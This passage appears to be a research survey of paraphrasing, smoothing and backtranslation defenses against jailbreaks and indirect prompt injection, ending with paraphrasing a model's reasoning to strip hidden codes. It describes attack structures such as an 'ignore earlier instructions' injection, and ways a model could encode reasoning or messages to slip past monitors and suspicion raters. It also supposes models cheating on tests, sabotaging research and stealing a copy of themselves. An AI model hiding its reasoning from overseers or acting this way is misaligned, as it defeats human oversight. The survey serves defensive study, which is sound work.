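Because of these drawbacks, Jain and colleagues recommend pairing the paraphraser with a detector and rewriting only the prompts that the detector flags. Their detector used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Strings of unrelated tokens have very high perplexity. The detector caught at least 99% of the suffix attacks on each of five models.

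The detector also flagged between 6% and 9% of ordinary prompts, depending on whether it scored the whole prompt or short stretches of it. Jain and colleagues considered blocking that many honest users unacceptable. Paraphrasing the flagged prompts is gentler, because users flagged by mistake still get an answer. If 9% of honest prompts are paraphrased and each loses 10% in quality, the average loss across all honest prompts is below 1%.

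The real figure may be higher, since the flagged prompts are probably not typical. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. A paraphraser is also most likely to damage these kinds of text.

A detector of this kind also determines which attacks are paraphrased. In tests on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model, Shi and colleagues found that a perplexity filter detected 75% of the attacks that ended in random tokens and none of those written in fluent English. In a system that paraphrases only flagged prompts, the fluent attacks would reach the protected model in their original wording.

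### An attacker who knows about the paraphraser

An adaptive attacker can get a suffix past the paraphraser only by making the paraphraser write it. Jain and colleagues tested whether an attacker with full access to the paraphraser could do this, running the same kind of search against Llama 2 as the paraphraser. The search found a prompt that made Llama 2, when told to paraphrase, return a chosen ten-token attack string exactly. They report one such example, with a string half as long as their usual suffixes, and give no success rate. The experiment shows that the attack can work but gives little idea of how reliably.

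Attackers usually cannot access the internals of a commercial paraphraser. Without that access, they would have to develop the prompt on a different paraphraser and hope it also worked on the real one. Jain and colleagues left open whether it would.

"Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models" defends paraphrasing partly on the grounds that attacks on language models take so much computation. The attack it tested was limited to 513,000 model evaluations, and the paper estimates that attacks of this type need five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers. A defense that forces the attacker to solve a second search problem is therefore useful even if it can be broken in principle. The paper warns that better search methods could remove this advantage. An attacker can also avoid the search by writing a jailbreak in ordinary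 language, which a faithful paraphrase may preserve.

Most of the later evidence on adaptive attackers comes from a related problem, in which the attacker is not the user.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Many models read emails, web pages and files on a user's behalf. In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in that material, hoping the model will follow them as if the user had given them. For example, a user asks for a summary of the latest email, and the email tells the model to send the user's passport number to a stranger. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may not help, because sending an email is a normal request. A defender who uses paraphrasing here rewrites the retrieved material and leaves the user's request unchanged.

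Most planted instructions are in plain language, and a faithful paraphrase of an instruction still contains it, so it isn't obvious that this defense should work. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) gives a reason to expect some benefit. The strongest attack in that study had several parts in a fixed order: a fake answer that made the user's task look finished, a line telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and then the attacker's task. A paraphraser may merge or reorder these parts, and the trick then stops working.

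The researchers tested this with GPT-4 as both the paraphraser and the protected model. They used each of seven language tasks as the user's task and as the attacker's. The attacker's score in the table is GPT-4's average performance on the seven planted tasks. The user's score is its performance on the user's task without an attack. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| User's task | Attacker's score, no defense | Attacker's score, paraphrased | User's score, no defense | User's score, paraphrased |
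|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting duplicate sentences | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Correcting grammar | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Detecting hateful text | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Judging sentiment | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Detecting spam | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Summarizing | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.22 |

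On average, paraphrasing cut the attacker's score from 0.75 to about 0.21. It reduced the score more than any of the four other preventive methods in the study, which included putting quotation marks around the data and repeating the user's instruction after it. But paraphrasing also harmed the user's task the most, with an average loss of 0.14, compared with 0.02 to 0.08 for the others.

The losses varied widely between tasks. Three of the tasks lost 0.06 or less and one improved slightly, because paraphrasing doesn't change whether a review is cheerful or an advertisement is spam. Grammar correction collapsed because the user wants the original sentence back with its mistakes repaired, and the paraphraser has already replaced that sentence. The scoring method made this look even worse, since it compares the wording of the answer with human corrections and gives little credit for correct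 grammar in other words. The summarization score also counts shared words, so part of that loss may be harmless rewording. The drop in detecting hateful text is probably real damage, because a paraphraser that softens an insult, or declines to repeat it, removes the evidence that the protected model needs.

### Newer tests and adaptive attacks

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested paraphrasing on the passport scenario with three automated methods of writing the planted text. Actor Critic and TAP produce fluent instructions, while Beam Search adds a string of random tokens. The researchers used planted emails to test Gemini 1.5 and planted calendar invitations to test Gemini 2.0. The last column gives the results after they reran the attack methods with the paraphraser in place, as an adaptive attacker would.

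| Attack method | Gemini 1.5 Flash, no defense | Gemini 1.5 Flash, paraphrased | Gemini 2.0, no defense | Gemini 2.0, paraphrased | Gemini 2.0, paraphrased, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 97.6% | 1% | 96.8% | 53.0% | 31.2% |
| Beam Search | 84.4% | 0% | 98.6% | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| TAP | 82.4% | 40% | 100% | 77.4% | 95.2% |

Paraphrasing stopped two of the three attacks almost completely on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and results were similar on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The third attack, TAP, still succeeded in 40% of cases on Flash and 36.4% on Pro, so Shi and colleagues overstate the result when they say that paraphrasing brought success close to zero for all attacks.

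Paraphrasing was a much weaker defense on Gemini 2.0. The scenario also changed, so the newer model may not be the only cause, but Shi and colleagues do find that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. Attacks may not need such exact wording to mislead these models. On Gemini 2.0, paraphrasing weakened Beam Search more than the other attacks, as expected, because Beam Search relies partly on meaningless tokens.

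Two of the three attacks became less successful when the researchers adapted them. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended model gave the search programs poor feedback, so they missed existing attacks. An attacker can use whichever version of each attack works better, so the success rates that matter for security are 53.0%, 17.6% and 95.2%. An attacker can also choose the most effective of the three methods, TAP, whose success rate the paraphraser reduced from 100% to 95.2%. TAP needs no access to a model's internals, so keeping the paraphraser's internals secret gives little protection against it. The tests left out the additional safeguards that surround Gemini in Google's products.

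Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker full access in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. Adapting the attack to a paraphraser raised its success rate from 8% to 54% on an agent built on Llama 3 and from 53% to 79% on one built on Vicuna.

Paraphrasing did little harm to normal use in the Gemini 1.5 tests. Across 10,000 summaries of harmless emails, the average quality score on Flash rose slightly, from 0.287 to 0.305. However, summarizing is less sensitive to small changes in wording than many tasks, and Shi and colleagues caution that results could be worse for texts with many details. Paraphrasing also adds an unavoidable delay because the protected model has to wait for the rewritten email, whereas a classifier that looks for attacks can run while the model works on its answer.

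Some systems retrieve documents by comparing them with the user's question. A defender can paraphrase the question first, hoping that a document planted by an attacker will no longer match it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested this on 11 collections of documents. Paraphrasing usually reduced how often the planted document appeared in the top five results by less than 10%, and did not reduce it at all when the attacker had prepared for several phrasings of the question. This would be expected if the retrieval system matches texts by meaning, because paraphrasing preserves the question's meaning.

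### Removing instructions instead of rewording them

A planted instruction is part of a document's meaning, so a defender who wants to remove it must deliberately give up some fidelity, as recent designs do. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, uses a paraphraser that is told to remove any commands or instruction-like language and to preserve code, file paths and numbers exactly. The preservation rule protects details that ordinary paraphrasing tends to damage. It also creates an exemption for instructions inside code blocks, which the paraphraser is told both to remove and to preserve.

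In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) delete suspicious text instead of rewording it. Their "sanitizer" is a model that reads the user's task and each piece of retrieved material, then removes whatever looks like a planted instruction. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as banking and travel while attackers plant instructions in its sources. With GPT-4o as the agent, attack success fell from 57.7% to zero. The agent completed fewer tasks when there was no attack (74%, down from 83%) but more when there was one (69%, up from 50%). On a second benchmark, the sanitizer reduced attack success from 68.8% to 16.3%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute most of the remaining successes to planted tasks that the sanitizer had no reason to delete because they were harmless.

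One of their main conclusions is that the attacks in these benchmarks are weak, and that such a simple defense should not have been able to stop them all. They do not present the zero as proof of security. A sanitizer, like a paraphraser, also has to read the attacker's text and could follow an instruction in it.

The strongest defense in the Gemini 2.0 tests is a separate model that is given only the user's request and the action the protected model is about to take, and checks whether the action plausibly follows from the request. If a user asks for a summary and the model tries to send an email, the mismatch is visible without reading the document. Even adaptive attacks succeeded against this defense in at most 3% of cases. It can miss attacks when the attacker wants something close to what the user asked for. When a user tells the model to forward work emails to another account, a planted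 instruction that changes only the address may look like part of the request.

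## Combining several rewrites to resist jailbreaks

A paraphraser may break a jailbreak on one attempt and leave it working on the next. Smoothing reduces the dependence on any single rewrite. The defender makes several altered copies of a prompt, runs the model on each, and uses a vote over the answers to determine what the user gets. The idea comes from computer vision, where a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and the most common label becomes the final one.

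### How smoothing works

A smoothing defense handles each prompt in four steps:

1. It makes several copies of the prompt and alters each one at random.
2. The protected model answers each copy separately.
3. A judge, usually another model or a simple program, labels each answer as harmful or harmless.
4. The majority label wins, and the system returns one randomly chosen answer with that label.

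Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, applied this to jailbreaks by changing characters in copies of the prompt. Their method inserts random characters, replaces scattered ones or overwrites a short block. They designed it against GCG, the suffix search that Jain and colleagues had also tested. With scattered replacements and more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. Even two copies cut it to 13.9% on Vicuna.

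Random typos also make harmless prompts harder to read. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, changing 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies of a prompt lowered Vicuna's accuracy from 77.4% to 71.9%. SmoothLLM was also less reliable against PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps revising a readable prompt until the target model complies. It cut PAIR's success by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4. Robey and colleagues suggested that future work replace the typos with paraphrases.

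### What a vote can add

Let p be the probability that one altered copy still jailbreaks the model, and N the number of copies. If the copies fail independently, the probability that the attack wins the vote is

P(attack wins) = Σ C(N, t) pᵗ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t greater than N/2

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. For five copies and p = 0.3, the attack needs at least three successes. The probabilities of exactly three, four and five are 0.132, 0.028 and 0.002, which add up to 0.163 before rounding. Voting therefore almost halves the failure rate. With ten copies it falls to 0.047.

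Voting helps only if p, the probability that a single rewrite fails, is below one half. If p is 0.6, a majority of five rewrites fails with probability 0.68, so the vote does worse than a single rewrite.

The formula also assumes that the rewrites fail independently. Suppose that 30% of attacks survive every rewrite and the other 70% survive none. A single rewrite fails 30% of the time, and so does a vote among any number of them. Less extreme cases are nearly as bad. If a quarter of attacks survive each rewrite with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1, a single rewrite still fails with probability 0.3, and a majority vote of five fails with probability 0.25.

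An attacker can exploit randomness too, by submitting the same prompt repeatedly. If a defended system fails 16.3% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) therefore counts a harmful goal as achieved if any attempt within a fixed budget works. By this measure, harmful requests with no jailbreak succeeded against an undefended Vicuna for 58% of goals within 5 attempts and 98% within 80.

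### SemanticSmooth

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou et al., 2025) replaces the typos with changes meant to keep the prompt's meaning. Its method, SemanticSmooth, has circulated since early 2024 and uses seven transformations. Three change individual words by correcting spelling, putting verbs into the past tense or substituting synonyms. Three rework the whole prompt by translating it into French, summarizing it or paraphrasing it. The last reformats the prompt with headings and lists. The protected model makes all these changes itself, following a different instruction for each.

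A small policy network assigns each transformation a probability based on the prompt. During training, it receives a reward when a transformed attack leads to a refusal or a transformed ordinary prompt leads to a correct answer, and an equal penalty when either fails. The policy can learn to choose summarization for prompts that look like attacks and only spelling correction for ordinary ones. Training scores one transformation at a time, which takes less compute than running a full vote. After training, the system draws ten transformations from the policy's probabilities and takes a majority vote.

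Ji and colleagues first tested attacks written for the undefended model. The table shows their results on Vicuna. PromptRS is an attack that refines a jailbreak prompt by random search. The last two columns give scores on ordinary tasks, where higher is better.

| Defense | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | PromptRS succeeds | Following instructions | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 46.8% | 68.4% |
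| One paraphrase | 22.7% | 42.0% | 56.0% | 29.8% | 34.8% |
| SmoothLLM, replaced characters | 2.7% | 50.0% | 57.3% | 18.7% | 25.6% |
| Vote over ten paraphrases | 15.3% | 44.0% | 52.7% | 40.7% | 49.6% |
| Vote over ten summaries | 5.3% | 26.7% | 32.0% | 29.1% | 58.4% |
| Vote, transformations chosen at random | 8.7% | 46.7% | 47.3% | 30.7% | 56.9% |
| Vote, transformations chosen by the policy | 4.0% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 44.2% | 67.4% |

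The policy gave strong protection and kept scores close to those of the undefended model. It had been trained on GCG and PAIR prompts, though not the ones in the test, so the PromptRS result is better evidence of how it handles unfamiliar attacks. On GPT-3.5, each of the three attacks succeeded less than 7% of the time, and the instruction-following score fell from 64.3% to 59.4%. Llama 2's score fell further, from 44.7% to 31.1%, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the model being worse at carrying out the transformations faithfully.

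Ji and colleagues also ran PAIR and PromptRS directly against the defended models. PAIR's success against the policy version rose from 6.7% to 22.0% on GPT-3.5 and from 22.0% to 36.0% on Vicuna, but fell from 27.3% to 2.7% on Llama 2. PromptRS's success on Vicuna fell from 28.7% to 22.7%. The drop on Llama 2 may be weak evidence for the defense, because PAIR was also much less successful against the undefended Llama 2 in this test (19.3%, compared with 83.3% before).

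Voting over paraphrases alone added little. The GPT-3.5 results allow the cleanest comparison because GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases for both the single rewrite and the vote. PromptRS succeeded 24.0% of the time against one paraphrase and 25.3% against ten. If ten rewrites each failed independently with probability 0.24, the attack would succeed less than 7% of the time, even if every tie went to the attacker, so the failures were evidently far from independent.

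Summaries protected Vicuna much better than paraphrases did, and they are less faithful to the prompt. Ji and colleagues describe a PAIR prompt that asks for help with mail fraud as part of a fictional plot. A summary may drop the fiction and leave the request plainly stated, whereas correcting the spelling changes almost nothing. Summaries also lowered performance more on the instruction-following test, where small requirements matter.

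When Ji and colleagues examined 100 GCG prompts paraphrased by Vicuna, the suffix had disappeared in only 17. In the others, Vicuna had turned it into a readable instruction, such as a request for a cheerful tone or a particular format. This complicates the usual explanation that paraphrasing stops GCG by discarding a meaningless suffix. Human evaluators saw two such paraphrases and one answer to an original attack prompt, and picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A paraphraser can therefore preserve some of what the suffix means to the model and still disable most of these attacks.

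### Why a persuasive story survives the vote

Some jailbreaks use a role-play, an invented emergency or a plausible professional reason for asking. Every faithful rewrite keeps that story, so the rewrites may differ in every sentence and still give the model the same reason to comply. The model's failures across rewrites are therefore correlated, and adding more rewrites does not remove the shared cause.

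Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, define semantic jailbreaks as prompts that read as ordinary language and contain no short passage whose removal would disarm them. The lack of such a passage undermines SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee, which assumes that the attack sits in a suffix and fails once at least k of its characters change. Robey and colleagues use this assumption to calculate p, then apply the voting formula. If no permitted number of character changes disarms the prompt, every copy remains dangerous and the guarantee offers no protection. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic guarantee for SmoothLLM instead.

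Newer guarantees have a similar limit. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes a form of smoothing that keeps only a random selection of the prompt's tokens in each copy. It guarantees a stable verdict as long as the attacker changed no more than a certain number of tokens. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and each copy keeps ten. The probability that a copy contains none of the attacker's changes is 0.58 if the attacker changed five tokens, but 0.0006 if the attacker rewrote half the prompt as a story. Keeping fewer tokens would improve the odds but leave the model less text from which to judge the request.

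Pratap and colleagues tested six defenses, including SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth, on six open-weight models, using 100 publicly circulating jailbreak prompts that were not adapted to the defenses. SmoothLLM's random typos made the attacks more successful, perhaps because the typos obscured the harmful request without making it unreadable. Judging errors can also distort the results of such tests. Robey and colleagues found that heavily altered prompts often led the model to reply that the question was not valid, and that some judges count this reply as a successful jailbreak. Pratap and colleagues conclude that, for a given kind of attack, the choice of model affects safety more than the choice of defense.

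*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested SemanticSmooth with five paraphrases on two models that accept both images and text. It counted a harmful behavior as obtained if any attack in its collection succeeded. Attackers still obtained 81% of the behaviors from the first model and 83% from the second, compared with 94% from the second without a defense. On the first model, the whole improvement was against one attack that disguises requests as code. The defended models refused 24% and 50% of harmless requests, but smoothing was not the cause, since each model refused at least as many without it.

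### Backtranslation

*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) removes the story by working from the model's answer. The protected model answers the original prompt, but the system withholds the answer. A second model reads only this answer and guesses what the user asked for, choosing the most harmful request if several would fit. The protected model then receives the guessed request. If it refuses, the system also refuses the original prompt. Otherwise, the user gets the original answer.

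In one example, PAIR disguised a request to steal from a charity as a role-play about a heist. A paraphrase kept the role-play, and GPT-3.5 complied. The second model inferred the request "Steal from a high-value target" from that answer, and GPT-3.5 refused that request. The inferred request lost some of the prompt but kept the part that mattered for deciding whether to refuse. Working from the answer also helps because an attacker has less control over it than over the prompt.

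Wang and colleagues tested this on 50 harmful requests. The AutoDAN attack evolves readable prompts, and PAP uses persuasive arguments. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack and protected model | No defense | SmoothLLM | One paraphrase | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Vicuna | 92% | 8% | 16% | 2% |
| AutoDAN, Vicuna | 96% | 76% | 70% | 4% |
| PAIR, GPT-3.5 | 64% | 30% | 22% | 12% |
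| PAIR adapted to the defense, GPT-3.5 | 64% | 72% | 36% | 24% |
| PAIR adapted to the defense, Vicuna | 92% | 98% | 96% | 44% |
| PAP, GPT-3.5 | 92% | 80% | 62% | 30% |

Backtranslation was the most effective of the three defenses in every row, with the largest gains against readable attacks. However, some of these attack success rates may be too low. For every attack except PAP, the judge scored answers from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack, so an answer that gave most of the harmful information could count as a successful defense.

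Like a single paraphrase, backtranslation cannot protect a model that has not learned to refuse plainly worded harmful requests. It also fails if the second model fails to infer the harmful intent, which Wang and colleagues consider likely when an attack makes the target model answer in a cipher. They did not test attackers who could inspect the models' internals and adapt to the defense.

A wrong guess can also lead the system to refuse an honest user. To reduce this risk, Wang and colleagues check whether the guessed request S′ would plausibly produce the original answer. For the first n tokens of the answer, O₁ to Oₙ, they calculate

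l = (1/n) Σ log P(Oᵢ | S′, O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the protected model assigns to each token. If l is below −2, they ignore the guess and return the original answer. With this check, Vicuna's average answer quality on ordinary prompts was 6.34 out of 10, compared with 6.11 without it and 6.80 with no defense. On GPT-3.5, quality fell only from 8.71 to 8.60, while SmoothLLM reduced it to 7.35.

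Backtranslation roughly doubled the time Vicuna took on an ordinary prompt, from 42 to 87 seconds. Wang and colleagues cut the time to 50 seconds by stopping the second answer after 20 tokens, which is usually enough to recognize a refusal. The shorter version protected against GCG nearly as well.

### Comparisons with classifiers

A safety classifier is a model that reads a prompt or an answer and decides whether to block it. It doesn't have to preserve the user's wording or generate several answers. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues (not the 2026 jailbreaking survey with the same short title), tested SmoothLLM and several classifiers on Llama 3 8B against nine attacks. The survey includes SemanticSmooth in its classification of defenses but didn't test it. ActorAttack, in the last column below, spreads a harmful request over several messages.

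| Guardrail | Average attack success | GCG | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 13.0% | 22.7% |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 2.0% | 89.3% |
| Llama Guard, reads the answer | 22.5% | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| WildGuard, reads the prompt | 14.3% | 2.0% | 15.0% |
| GuardReasoner, reads the prompt | 13.5% | 0.0% | 14.3% |

SmoothLLM had the worst average, higher than the undefended model's, but ActorAttack caused all of that increase. Across the other eight attacks, SmoothLLM averaged 23.0%, compared with 23.8% for the undefended model. It worked well against GCG, the attack it was designed to stop, but did little overall against the rest.

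SmoothLLM also had one of the higher rates of false refusals. When WildGuard read only the prompt, it wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless prompts that look harmful, but less than 5% when it read the answer too. Llama Guard added almost no delay when it read only the prompt, while GuardReasoner, which reasons before giving a verdict, was among the slowest. SmoothLLM's main advantage was that it needed no extra GPU memory, because it does not load a second model.

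Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report more favorable results for paraphrasing in *PandaGuard*. They tested nine defenses on 49 models against 19 attacks and found that single paraphrases and SemanticSmooth were among the most protective. Smoothing used up to five times as many tokens as an undefended model, and some defenses reduced answer quality by up to 25%. Shen and colleagues consider a single paraphrase a practical compromise between protection, token use and answer quality.

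These studies may disagree partly because they count successful attacks differently. Shen and colleagues count only answers to which the judge gives the maximum score, so a rewrite that makes a harmful answer slightly less useful can count as blocking the attack completely. They also found that agreement between a judge that looks for refusal phrases and judges based on language models was only 0.07 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

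The delay from smoothing depends heavily on hardware. Ji and colleagues measured the average time to handle a GCG prompt on Vicuna.

| Defense | One graphics processor | Four graphics processors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 s | 0.24 s |
| One paraphrase | 1.74 s | 0.32 s |
| SmoothLLM, replaced characters | 7.76 s | 0.62 s |
| SemanticSmooth with the policy | 51.38 s | 3.41 s |

SemanticSmooth ran 15 times faster on four processors than on one. Quadrupling the hardware would not alone explain a speedup that large, so the two setups probably differed in other ways too. Running copies in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

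Luo and Han tested 15 defenses separately and in combination, including methods that modify prompts and classifiers for prompts and answers. No single defense was best against all 19 attacks, but well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss of answer quality. Their tests also show that some attacks quickly become outdated. On undefended GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, well-known persona prompts did worse than plain harmful requests. The best attack that disguises a request inside another task still succeeded for 98% of harmful goals on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4, within 36 attempts per goal.

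## Rewriting a model's reasoning while it works

A defender can also use a paraphraser on text that the protected model writes. The model writes part of its reasoning, the paraphraser rewords it, and the model continues from the reworded version. The defender does this in case the model is hiding something in its wording.

### Why overseers read a model's reasoning

A model's chain of thought can reveal things its final answer leaves out. For example, a model that plans to cheat on a programming test may write down the plan before it writes the code. But Anthropic cautions that English may not capture every reason for a decision, and that a model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached the answer.

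A model can do only a limited amount of thinking between one token and the next, because it produces each token by passing information through a fixed sequence of layers. To reason for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and build on them, which gives overseers some protection. Roger and Greenblatt point out that a code would remove this limit on hidden reasoning, because the model could write its intermediate results in a form only it can read. A model with 100 layers could then perform up to 100,000 hidden steps in a row over 1,000 tokens, instead of 100.

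Ordinary training might encourage such a code. Developers reward correct answers, but they may also penalize reasoning that is too long or that users dislike. A model that encodes its reasoning can avoid the penalty and still get the answer right.

In Roger and Greenblatt's election experiment, GPT-3.5 needed the election year to give answers that matched the user's politics. It succeeded 54% of the time when it answered directly and 80% of the time when its opening sentence encoded the year. Opening with one of the code's 18 sentences at random didn't help, so the improvement came from the code rather than the extra words. Even with explicit training, the model failed to learn to use the code accurately in two of six runs.

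### The procedure

The defense interrupts the reasoning at regular intervals:

1. The model writes a passage, such as a paragraph.
2. The paraphraser rewrites it.
3. The system replaces the original passage with the rewrite.
4. The model reads the problem and the rewritten reasoning, then writes the next passage.

The third step is essential because a model that can still see its original words can still read any code in them. But overseers may want to keep the originals for themselves. Sheffield and colleagues note that a paraphraser might remove something true and revealing that the model mentioned but did not need for its reasoning.

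The paraphraser also has to interrupt the model often. Suppose a model spends 30 paragraphs reasoning in a hidden code about which part of a program its overseers check least, then writes, "I'll start with the payment module." If the paraphraser rewrites the text only at the end, it removes the hidden code but keeps the meaning of that sentence, so the model can still act on its secret reasoning.

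Sheffield and colleagues would let the paraphraser change content as well as wording. For instance, it could replace a 20-digit number with a random one if the number doesn't follow from anything else in the reasoning. They acknowledge that a model could still give ordinary words private meanings, such as using "good" to mean "bad", but they doubt it would easily find an elaborate system of this kind.

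The procedure can also serve as a spot check. Sheffield and colleagues imagine a model that has to sabotage many research papers to do serious harm and think carefully about each one. Overseers could rerun a sample of its work with a paraphraser and look for substantial differences. Such checks would be much less useful against a model that uses a code only once, for example to steal a copy of itself.

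### An early test

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's answers depended on the exact wording of its reasoning. The test used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, including school science and algebra. The model's reasoning averaged four sentences. A paraphraser reworded the first sentence, then the first two, and so on. Each time, the model wrote the rest of the reasoning and then chose an answer.

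The researchers did not show the paraphraser the question, to avoid encouraging it to write reasoning that led to the correct answer. They also avoided paraphrasing the whole chain of thought, because its last sentences almost always state the answer, which a paraphrase would preserve.

Accuracy barely changed on almost all the tests, no matter how many sentences the paraphraser reworded. Lanham and colleagues inferred that information encoded in the phrasing of the reasoning was unlikely to be why reasoning improved accuracy.

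But reasoning made a large difference only on the algebra questions, where it raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. It raised accuracy by less than five points on six other tests and lowered it by almost five on the last. A hidden code could hardly have helped much where reasoning itself made so little difference, so the algebra questions provide the best evidence. The rewriting was also not always thorough. In the example that the researchers print, the only change to one sentence was the removal of a comma.

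### Measuring how much a text can hide

Roger and Greenblatt took the result as a sign that models of the time did not use encoded reasoning on such problems. To find out how well paraphrasing would work against a model that did, they built codes themselves and measured how much information survived:

1. An encoder answers a question and hides a random string of bits in the answer.
2. A paraphraser rewrites the answer.
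3. A decoder that knows the code tries to recover the bits.
4. A judge model compares the quality of the answers before and after the rewrite.

The quality check is needed because training would remove a code that ruined the answers, and developers would not use a paraphraser that ruined them.

Roger and Greenblatt tested six codes. Two were adapted from text watermarks and spelled out a message through the model's choice of tokens. In the third, the encoder gave its age as a number from 0 to 63, which encodes six bits. In the fourth, it began with one of 16 set openings, which encodes four bits. In the last two, a model received a 30-bit message as six characters and had to find its own way to hide it, either directly or after planning in a private scratchpad. Models that hid it directly usually disguised the characters as an acronym or a name.

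Let n be the number of bits in the message and f the share of answers from which the decoder recovers the whole message. If every other attempt produces a random wrong message, the average amount of information that gets through per answer, called the capacity, is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

The subtracted terms measure how unpredictable the decoder's output still is to someone who knows the true message. A decoder that guesses at random among 16 openings is right one time in 16, and the formula then gives a capacity of zero. For a 30-bit message that survives in 5% of answers, the formula gives about 1.2 bits.

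In that second case, 19 out of 20 answers carry nothing and the other carries all 30 bits, so an occasional answer can carry a complete message even when the average is low. The formula also underestimates the capacity because it ignores partly recovered messages, but two other estimation methods led to similar conclusions.

### The two defenses and their results

Roger and Greenblatt used GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser with two sets of instructions. Under the plain instructions, GPT-3.5 had to change the format and phrasing but keep all the information in the answer. Under the context-aware instructions, it also received the question and had to keep only the information relevant to answering it.

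The difference matters for a code like the stated age. If an answer begins by claiming that the chatbot is 37 years old, a faithful paraphrase has to repeat the claim, which preserves the encoded message. A context-aware paraphraser can drop the claim because the age is irrelevant to the question.

Without a paraphraser, some codes hid several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. Paraphrasing almost always reduced this to less than 2 bits. Only the acronym and scratchpad codes still carried more than 1 bit after paraphrasing, and they lowered answer quality the most. GPT-3.5's answers to the math questions averaged about 750 characters, so 2 bits per answer is roughly 2.7 bits per kilobyte. Roger and Greenblatt give the limit as 3 bits per kilobyte.

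At that rate, 20 kilobytes of reasoning, or about 3,400 words, could still carry 60 bits. That is only seven characters of ordinary text, too few for a detailed plan, but it is enough to record 14 of the election years from the earlier demonstration or the answers to 60 yes-or-no questions. An agent that writes a megabyte of reasoning could hide about 3,000 bits. Whether the limit is low enough depends on how much the model writes and how much information it needs to store.

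The paraphraser also had to preserve the quality of the reasoning. If GPT-3.5 ignored GPT-4's reasoning and solved the math problem from scratch, the system would lose the benefit of the stronger model. Roger and Greenblatt therefore compared context-aware paraphrasing with simpler ways of removing hidden information, such as deleting the reasoning or having GPT-3.5 write new reasoning with GPT-4's answer as a hint. Paraphrasing gave better results than any of these and kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. On more open-ended instructions, however, it lowered quality scores by 8%.

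### What the limit depends on

The figure of 3 bits per kilobyte holds only if the paraphraser is weaker than the model it rewrites and, for the reason given above, can see the question. Roger and Greenblatt met the first condition in most of their experiments by using GPT-3.5 to paraphrase GPT-4.

Another condition is that developers penalize odd-looking answers, since a paraphraser may not detect that a strange detail is a message. When a user asked for a story, one encoder set it in a town whose name, NNOLMH, was the hidden message. The paraphraser kept the name because characters and places in a story need names.

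Roger and Greenblatt explain with a short calculation why such codes are hard to stop. Suppose that the decoder and the paraphraser each notice a hidden string with probability q, independently of each other. The string gets through if the decoder notices it and the paraphraser does not, so the average capacity is about

nq(1 − q)

For a 30-bit string and q = 0.9, that is 2.7 bits per answer, although the paraphraser misses only one string in ten. With q = 0.5, it is 7.5 bits.

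To catch these codes, Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-3.5 rate how suspicious each answer looked and penalized those in the upper half of the scale. This exposed the cruder acronyms. They then let the encoder check its answers with a similar rating and replace any suspicious one with an ordinary answer with no hidden message. The improved code still conveyed an average of 2 bits per answer after paraphrasing, without being penalized.

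Finally, the limit assumes that developers would finish training the reasoning model first, then train a paraphraser against whatever codes the model had learned. Roger and Greenblatt therefore left out codes that jailbreak the paraphraser or exploit its particular blind spots. They did not train a paraphraser, so they did not test whether training would stop such codes.

It is unclear whether the estimate is too high or too low for real models. Some of the codes relied on programs that a model could not easily run in its head, and the encoder and decoder had agreed on the method in advance. Both conditions make the estimate more cautious. But a more advanced model might discover irregularities in language that its human designers had not thought to use.

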